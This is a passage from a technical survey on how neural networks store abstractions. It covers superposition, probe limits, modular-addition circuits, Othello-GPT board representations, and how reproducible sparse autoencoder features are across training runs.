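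*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a group of features to be in superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the group, and a single reader must be able to recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Network B from the first section fails the overlap condition because its feature directions are perpendicular, even though both of its neurons respond to both features.

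Neurons that respond to several features are therefore weak evidence of superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists causes of such neurons besides rotation, including penalties applied during training and noise that makes a network store features redundantly. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks.

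### Toy models

Much of the theory goes back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained toy networks whose features they knew in advance. Each network compresses a list f of n feature values into m neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. The reader measures the activations along each direction, adds an offset b, and replaces negative results with zero.

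The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. As the researchers made them sparser, the trained networks packed more of them into shared dimensions. The packed features often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs on a line, triangles and pentagons in a plane, and tetrahedra in three dimensions.

### Two features on one neuron

The neuron mentioned in an earlier section stores two features as the difference h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on a share p = 0.05 of inputs, independently of the other.

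| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU reader is wrong only when both features are active, which has probability p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so the share of it that the reader explains is

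1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

or 94.7 percent here. The best linear reader explains only half, because half of the variance in h comes from f₂ and a linear reader has no way to remove it.

Training favours this arrangement because it lowers the average error. A network that stored only f₁ and always guessed 0 for f₂ would have an average squared error of p, or 0.05. Storing both features gives an error of 2p², or 0.005. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes the same comparison for larger toy networks. Adding a feature opposite an existing one brings a gain proportional to p and a loss proportional to p², so the paper concludes that a network without superposition is never optimal if its features are independent and rarely active.

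The gain depends on a nonlinear reader. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses a similar network with independent features. With a linear reader, the network can reduce its error by at most an amount proportional to pm, which is no better than giving m features a neuron each and dropping the rest. The reduction can be proportional to pm³ if the reader cubes its results and there are more than m³ features, all very rare. Doubling the number of neurons then multiplies the reduction by eight instead of two.

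### Three features in a plane

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The table shows what a reader with no offset finds along the three directions.

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
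| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reader is exact when one feature is active. When two are active, it identifies the right features but halves their values. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when no feature is active, so no reader can tell these two cases apart. If each feature is independently active on 5 percent of inputs, all three are active together on only 1 input in 8,000, so this loss rarely matters.

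*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to store amounts of red, green and blue. Adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the activations, so a dark red (one third red and nothing else) produces the same activations as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). But if every colour contains at most two of the three components, the activations determine the colour. Sparsity helps because it rules out enough combinations that no two of the remaining ones share the same activations.

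### How wide must a layer be?

Suppose a layer stores n features, at most k of which are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many neurons the layer needs if one linear map has to read every feature with an error below ε, whichever features are active.

A width m of about k² log n/ε² is enough to keep interference below ε when k of n features are active. Each active feature can add interference in proportion to its overlap with the feature being read, so each overlap has to be below about ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow as k². The factor log n makes m large enough that no pair of features overlaps too much.

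Garg and colleagues also proved that no linear design can do much better. Consider the n × n table that shows how strongly each feature's reader responds to each feature. Ideally it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but its rank is at most m, and a low-rank table can't come close to that. If m is too small, some reader must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so they add up to a large error when those k features are active together.

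Sparse optimisation needs far fewer neurons. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total absolute size that would produce the observed activations. When k of n features are active, a classical result from compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery with a width of about k log(n/k). The reader must know the feature directions, and these must satisfy restricted isometry, meaning that the layer nearly preserves the distances between sparse combinations of features. Random directions usually satisfy this condition.

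| Reader | What it must recover | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of k features, with a small error | k² log n |
| A linear map followed by an offset and a ReLU | Which features are active, for every combination | k², up to logarithmic factors |
| A linear map followed by an offset and a ReLU | Which features are active, for nearly all random combinations | k log n |
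| Sparse optimisation | Every combination, exactly | k log(n/k) |

These formulas omit constant factors. If those factors were all 1, a layer of 4,096 neurons storing ten million features could have about 400 features active at once with sparse optimisation, but only about 16 with a linear map.

The two middle rows use the same kind of reader. Garg and colleagues proved that adding an offset and a ReLU doesn't significantly reduce the width needed in the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues showed that such readers do much better on typical inputs, where interference from different features partly cancels. They assume that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that the directions are well spread out.

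This average case is probably more relevant to a trained network, because the next layer consists of linear maps followed by nonlinearities and can't run a sparse optimisation in one step. If that layer detects a feature reliably, a similarly simple reader should be able to detect it too. But if extracting a feature takes a few later steps together, no such reader may be able to detect it.

### A failed linear probe

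Shi and colleagues show that if n uncorrelated features with equal variance share m neurons, linear readers explain on average at most m/n of the features' variance, however sparse the features are. With ten times as many features as neurons, the limit is a tenth.

This is compatible with the finding that a linear map can read a huge number of sparse features with a small error, because the two results measure error differently. Suppose a feature is active on 1 input in 10,000 and a linear reader is always off by about 0.1. Its output is roughly 1 when the feature is active and roughly 0 otherwise, so a threshold at 0.5 detects the feature every time. But the feature's variance is only about 0.0001, while the reader's average squared error is 0.01, so the reader explains much less variance than always guessing zero would.

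A low linear score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, so someone searching for a rare concept should also try a threshold and, if that fails, a nonlinear reader. In the example of two features on one neuron, a threshold identifies f₁ correctly on 399 of 400 inputs.

A linear reader can recover a feature accurately using a direction far from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues constructed a layer in which the two directions are almost perpendicular for every feature, yet the readings are accurate. This requires long vectors, because the two directions nearly coincide when the storing and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the error is small.

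### Storing features and computing with them

Networks must also compute new features from the ones they store, such as whether a text is both in French and about law. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. The number of features that m neurons can store grows exponentially with m, as long as few are active at once. But if a few layers of width m must be able to carry out any task in certain large families, the number of new features they can compute grows no faster than about m².

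The limit comes from counting the bits that a network's weights must store. Suppose a network has to output a million ANDs, each true when a particular pair of features is active, and the same design must work for any order of the outputs. The weights must then specify the order, which takes about 18 million bits. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights, so at one bit per weight, a single layer would need at least 4,300 neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. A network that has to compute only one particular set of ANDs may need far fewer neurons.

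It's less clear how often training finds such solutions. In one experiment, a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute a simple function of 100 sparse features better than if it had handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage disappeared when they removed an accidental linear mixing of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network without the mixing but penalized the fourth power of each error, which gives large errors much more weight. This network did share its neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 of the 50 and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features.

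Computation in superposition can also make probe results misleading. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a linear map can recover the AND of any pair of features from suitable networks with random weights. A probe for "in French and about law" may therefore succeed even if no later layer uses that combination.

### The same features, packed differently

Two networks can store the same features but combine them differently. Suppose each network has two neurons and stores four features: whether a text is in French, contains code, is about law, or is about cooking. Each feature is active on 5 percent of texts, independently of the others.

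| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | French − code | law − cooking |
| Network 2 | French − law | code − cooking |

A ReLU reader explains 94.7 percent of the variance of every feature in both networks. But the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's explains only half the variance, and their CKA similarity, the measure from the previous section, is 0.5. Unlike the activations of gear networks A and B, theirs are not linear functions of each other, even though the two networks share every feature.

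*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves that for uncorrelated features with equal variance, CKA depends on how the features' directions overlap in each network. If both networks pack the same n features at random into m neurons, and m is much smaller than n, the expected score is about m/n. With 10,000 shared features and 1,000 neurons, for example, the score would be only about 0.1. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them were more compressed.

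Liu and colleagues then trained a reader to recover one network's features before comparing that network with the other. When the layer was wide enough to recover the features, a linear map from them predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that separating the features also increased agreement between trained image networks, and between these networks and brains.

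The theorem on equal predictions rules out such differences in the last hidden layer, but ruling them out in middle layers requires much stronger assumptions.

The data can also influence how networks pack their features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the overlaps between feature directions in toy networks trained from different random starting weights. When the features were uncorrelated, the overlaps had a correlation of only about 0.17 between networks. When correlations extended across all the features, the correlation between networks rose to between 0.80 and 0.92.

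Features in real data are correlated, so real networks may pack them more consistently than the simplest toy models suggest. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the layer was narrow or training penalized large weights, words that often appeared together had similar directions. Interference between such words can improve the reconstruction. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage. If the features are so strongly correlated that they vary in only m dimensions, a linear reader can recover them all. But the similar directions may make it harder to tell whether a passage mentions Christmas or only December.

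Interference between two features depends on whether they are active together, as well as on how much their directions overlap. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that two features that are never active together don't interfere, whatever the angle between their directions.

### Recovering features by sparse coding

Sparsity can also help someone who doesn't know the feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining identifiability theorems with sparse coding. The theorems show that, under certain assumptions, a trained classifier's activations are a linear function of the factors that generated its data. Sparse coding then looks for a set of directions, a few of which can account for the activations on any one input. It alternates between estimating which directions are active on each input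 and adjusting the directions to reduce the error. Since the true factors are unknown, people or automated tests have to judge whether the results are interpretable.

To illustrate linearity, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was much better than chance, while adding the pixels gave no such match. But a sum can't represent which property belongs to which object. For example, "a blue triangle and a red square" gives the same sum as "a red triangle and a blue square".

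Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. The identifiability theorem they use assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are factors, but sparse coding is needed because the layer has fewer. The theorem on equal predictions still applies to the last hidden layer, because it compares two sets of activations and doesn't depend on the factors behind them. But even if two layers agree up to a linear map, independent component analysis can't find all the features, since it returns at most one axis per dimension of the layer.

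If we assume that the activations are linear in the features, sparsity can make the directions unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove this under three assumptions:

- The activations are exactly a weighted sum of at most k active features, with no negative weights.
- The directions satisfy a form of restricted isometry, so different sparse combinations always give clearly different activations.
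- Every combination of k features occurs, with enough variety in their values.

Any other set of directions that meets the same kind of restricted isometry condition and fits the activations exactly must then allow at least k active features per input. If it has fewer directions, it must allow at least 2k. If it has the same number of directions and also allows k active features per input, it must be the same set in a different order.

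Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. It is better to have separate words for "tree" and "pavement", even if you often see the two together. A single word for the pair might save effort when both are present, but to describe a tree on its own, you would then need that word and another meaning "without the pavement".

No dataset can come close to meeting the third assumption, because there are more than 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features out of a million. Another theorem in the same paper shows that smaller sets of directions that fit the data only approximately still recover the most common features. It assumes that the number of active directions is set appropriately and that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. The second condition matters because no amount of data can separate two features that always occur together.

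Even when sparse coding has only one right answer, it can be hard to find, because there are many local optima and the general problem is computationally intractable. Sparse autoencoders save time by estimating all the active features in one step, with a linear map followed by a nonlinearity. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this step is too simple to recover the features as well as possible, and suggest that this may be one reason the features it finds sometimes differ across models.

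## What if the abstraction is not a single direction?

The toy models of superposition give each feature its own direction. A network can also store an abstraction as a position on a circle, as a combination of other quantities, or in pieces across several layers. Modular arithmetic and the board game Othello are good test cases, because researchers know the right answer in advance and can tell when a reading of the network has missed something.

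### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as the days of the week do. If Sunday is 0 and Saturday is 6, four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps around to 2, or Tuesday. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned. With seven days instead of 113 numbers, the method works as follows.

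1. Place each number on a circle. One step is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine the two points using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for the sine. This gives the cosine and sine of 462.9 degrees, which is the same position as 102.9 degrees.
3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between this position and c's own position. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
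4. Repeat this on other circles, where each number takes more than one step at a time, and add up the scores. A circle of frequency 2 moves two steps per number.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday (0) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| Monday (1) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wednesday (3) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Thursday (4) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
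| Friday (5) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Saturday (6) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one circle, Tuesday leads by only 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60, because each circle has different runners-up.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula with only waves at these frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

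The sum therefore lies in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and linear readers can find all ten. But a linear reader trained to output the sum as an ordinary number from 0 to 112 could explain only about 0.6 percent of the variance from these ten quantities, although the network adds perfectly.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and found that some networks seemed to use another, which they called the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 5 and 4, the average lies at 231.4 degrees, halfway between them, and doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, the angle of the sum. The network can do this doubling using only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly follows cos 2t.

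The pizza method gives the right answer a lower score as the two inputs move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish the two sums. The network therefore needs several circles, so that inputs far apart on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network that added modulo 59, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

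Which method appeared depended on the architecture. Attention lets a transformer multiply quantities from different positions. Strong attention tended to produce clocks, while weak attention and wide layers tended to produce pizzas. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Others used neither, and their number embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

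Networks that use the same method can still differ in their frequencies. If two networks have no frequency in common, the waves in one are uncorrelated with the waves in the other, so the best linear map between them explains none of the variance. This is consistent with the theorem on equal predictions, because the networks give the same right answer but rank the other answers differently. In the table, a network with frequency 1 ranks Monday and Wednesday second, while a network with frequency 2 ranks Friday and Saturday second.

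### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

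A prime modulus such as 7 or 113 has no smaller factors, so the networks can use only an approximate version. In the table, frequency 1 gives high scores to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and frequency 2 to Tuesday, Friday and Saturday. Only Tuesday is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Its members are neighbours on the circle for that frequency, even if they are far apart in ordinary counting.

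They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies will put the right answer ahead of the others by a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically. When they replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves, many networks across a wide range of training settings kept perfect accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add more complicated waves.

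However, the plan doesn't specify how a network combines the inputs, only that it picks a few frequencies at random and finds where their groups of candidates overlap. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers use a handful of frequencies, while the simplest networks use all of them.

A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice. The researchers examined groups of first-layer neurons with the same frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the activations formed a flat disc, the shape expected of a pizza network. In networks that received the two numbers side by side, the activations instead formed a torus in four dimensions. The disc is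 a linear projection of the torus, so a linear map can turn the torus into the disc but not the disc into the torus.

Many of the same people wrote both papers. The shared disc doesn't fully explain why Zhong and colleagues found such different outputs. In the pizza network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, much more than it did in the clock network.

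Whether these networks converge depends on the level of description. Their frequencies differ and their circuits may differ too, but the overall plan appears to be the same. Someone who wants to read the sum from a particular network still has to find that network's frequencies, but if they know the plan, they know what to look for.

The right way to look for an abstraction can also depend on the task. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Ordering the numbers modulo 113 by exponent in the same way made the pattern of frequencies sparse and showed that the network multiplies by adding on a circle.

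### Mine or yours?

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data did not include the board, but only 0.01 percent of the model's predicted moves were illegal. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

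Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than their 26.7 percent error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represented the board linearly after all. It recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players take turns, so the same black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next.

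If we write m = 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and p = 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is the product mp, where 1 means black. If black and white are each to move half the time, m alone has no correlation with colour, and no weighted sum of m and p can produce their product, so a linear probe for colour fails. But a linear probe trained only on positions where black is about to move would work with the original labels, because "mine" and "black" would mean the same thing.

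*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the published Othello-GPT again with both sets of labels.

| Study and labels | Error of linear probe | Error of nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: black, white or empty | 20.4% (best layer) | 1.7% (best layer) |
| *How High Is 0.6?*: black, white or empty | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| *How High Is 0.6?*: mine, theirs or empty | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The nonlinear errors for black and white differ between the studies, so it is safest to compare errors within a row. A nonlinear probe has no advantage when the labels are "mine" and "theirs". *How High Is 0.6?* attributes the linear probe's accuracy on black and white to information about where the players had placed discs, so that probe may not have been detecting colour.

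Other models learn the board too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer network, which chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Editing this representation changed the moves as expected in a four-layer network, but not in the one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

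The Othello-GPT result is encouraging evidence that abstractions can be recovered, because a linear probe worked once researchers looked for the right quantity. But they knew the rules of the game and could guess it. The right quantity would be harder to guess for a concept such as consent, and if a linear probe failed, the failure wouldn't show whether the model lacked the concept or the labels were wrong.

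### Is a ring of days basic?

Circles also appear in language models. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that several models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. When they moved the activations to a different position on the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "what day is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly.

A linear reader can still identify a single day from a ring. If it measures how far the activations lie along Tuesday's direction, it gets the values in the frequency 1 column of the table: 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies Tuesday every time, even though a linear reader can explain only a third of the variance in whether the day is Tuesday. The same method can pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but not Tuesday and Thursday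 together, because Wednesday lies between them.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat such a ring as one feature or as several simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split either into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a ring aren't independent, since their squares always add up to 1, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.

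The other view is that there are seven features, one for each day. A word names only one day, so these features don't interfere with one another even if their directions overlap. The ring could then result from neighbouring days having similar directions, perhaps because people use the names of those days in similar ways. This account describes the activations equally well, but it doesn't explain why the days come in the right order or how a model might use that order.

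It's hard to design an intervention that would show whether a model uses the ring or seven separate features. Rotating the ring by a seventh of a turn moves each day's point onto the next day's, so Monday's answers should become Tuesday's in either case. Examining the later layers would be more informative. If they use the same rotation to compute "two days after" for all seven days, the model is computing with the ring. If the model stores a separate answer for each day, the seven features are a better description. The networks that add modulo 113 are a clear example of the first case, because they represent 113 values with ten numbers and compute with the angles.

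Both descriptions can also be useful, but listing the two coordinates and the seven days as separate components of the activations counts the same information twice, because the two coordinates already account for the whole ring. A later layer can still read "Tuesday" from the ring even if "Tuesday" is not one of the components that add up to it.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Some abstractions need more than one dimension because they consist of several probabilities. Suppose a machine is always in one of three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each state, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and update them after every symbol. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. They add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle.

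Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the symbols from processes of this kind. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the correct probabilities, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal.

A linear form makes sense here because the probability of each next symbol is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the hidden states. An abstraction can therefore have several dimensions and still be easy for a linear reader to extract. But someone looking for one direction per concept could find the three directions separately and miss that together they form a belief.

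### Information spread over neurons and layers

Network B in the gear example spreads speed over both of its neurons. Belief states can also be spread over several layers. Suppose two hidden states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The final layer only has to predict the next symbol, so it can drop the difference between the two states. For a process with this property, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief states from several layers together, but not from the final layer alone.

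A similar problem makes it harder to change an abstraction. Li and colleagues wanted to flip a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, but they expected a change at one layer to have little effect because later layers would also draw on earlier information about the original board. They therefore changed the activations at one layer and then again at every later layer, and could make the network predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

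### Equal outputs and disordered internals

A network might also store an abstraction as several separate copies. For example, one network could compute |x| as k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, which stores the slope once. Another could compute it as k₁ReLU(x) + k₂ReLU(−x) with k₁ = k₂ = 1, which stores the slope twice. Someone who found k₁ in the second network and changed it would alter the function only for positive x.

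*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, and entangled when mechanisms for unrelated things affect one another. For example, if a network counted bricks and apples in different ways, a probe that could read the number of bricks might fail on apples.

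Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network draws each picture by turning the position of a pixel into a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activations also form a picture. People had bred one of these networks to draw a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent.

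The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their internal structure differs. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in ways with no clear meaning.

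One objection is that the trained network might look just as tidy in another basis, like network B in the gear example. Kumar and colleagues tried a different basis for the activations and still found disorder. They also moved all the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of basis, and the bred skull again varied in more meaningful ways than the trained one. These results are good evidence that the axes aren't merely rotated, but they don't rule out a more complicated hidden order, like the one that powers of 3 reveal in multiplication.

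The evidence from large models is much weaker, because it mostly consists of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. Such failures suggest separate mechanisms, though a single unreliable mechanism could also cause them. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it could still be disordered inside, since the trained skull has no visible errors either. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone, because errors support it but a lack of errors doesn't count against it.

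Studies of mechanisms inside networks give somewhat better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Othello-GPT that found many narrow rules for updating the board. One rule applies only after a move to a particular square, and only when two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. The board is easy to read from the network, but the network seems to compute it using many special cases.

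*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach well-organized solutions to similar picture tasks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made the network's internals more regular by adding a term to the training objective, which left the picture almost unchanged.

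The difference can also matter when a network is trained further. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks repeatedly on one part of a function or picture and then checked the rest. The well-organized networks forgot much less, provided the new material fit the way they were organized. Both researchers also worked on the skull study. These experiments again used small networks, so we don't yet know how far the result extends to language models.

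Good organization wouldn't guarantee that networks learn the same abstraction either. Lehman and Stanley note that, between −1 and 1, |x| matches one section of a repeating triangle wave. One well-organized network could learn |x| and another the triangle wave, and both would fit all the data from that range perfectly.

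## Do searches without labels find the same features twice?

Researchers know which features to look for in a network trained on Othello or modular addition, but not in a language model. The most common tool for searching activations without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.

If searches of two networks find different features, either the networks differ or the search is unreliable. Training two SAEs on the same network removes this ambiguity, because any difference between the features they find must come from the search. For example, the two searches might find different sets of features that fit equally well.

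### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE turns activations h into a long list of values z, most of them zero, and then turns z back into an estimate of h:

z = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching value in z is how strongly the SAE uses it. A direction and the encoder weights that compute its value make up one entry of the dictionary. Researchers often call entries "latents" or "features", but an entry need not match any feature of the network.

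The original method starts from random weights and adjusts them to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most values at zero. The penalty also makes the remaining values too small. If one entry of unit length should have the value f and the SAE assigns it z, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = f − λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values, for example 64 out of 16,384. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) refitted the nonzero values of both types of SAE on a toy network. The values rose by 22.5 percent on average in the SAE with the penalty and hardly changed in the TopK SAE.

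### Two searches of one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Because the order of an SAE's entries is arbitrary, they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing between SAEs with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

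A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but it is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42 percent of their entries. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of each one's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap between runs fell when the dictionary was larger or more entries could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

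Some of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the entry was active. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Anyone who had trained only the other SAE would probably have missed this entry.

### What changes between runs

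In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. They did not compare encoders, so their rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs.

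The type of SAE made a large difference. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| SAE type | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
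| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with a penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. In the table, the SAE types that reconstruct activations better have fewer stable entries. Longer training didn't make the TopK dictionary fully stable. Its unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

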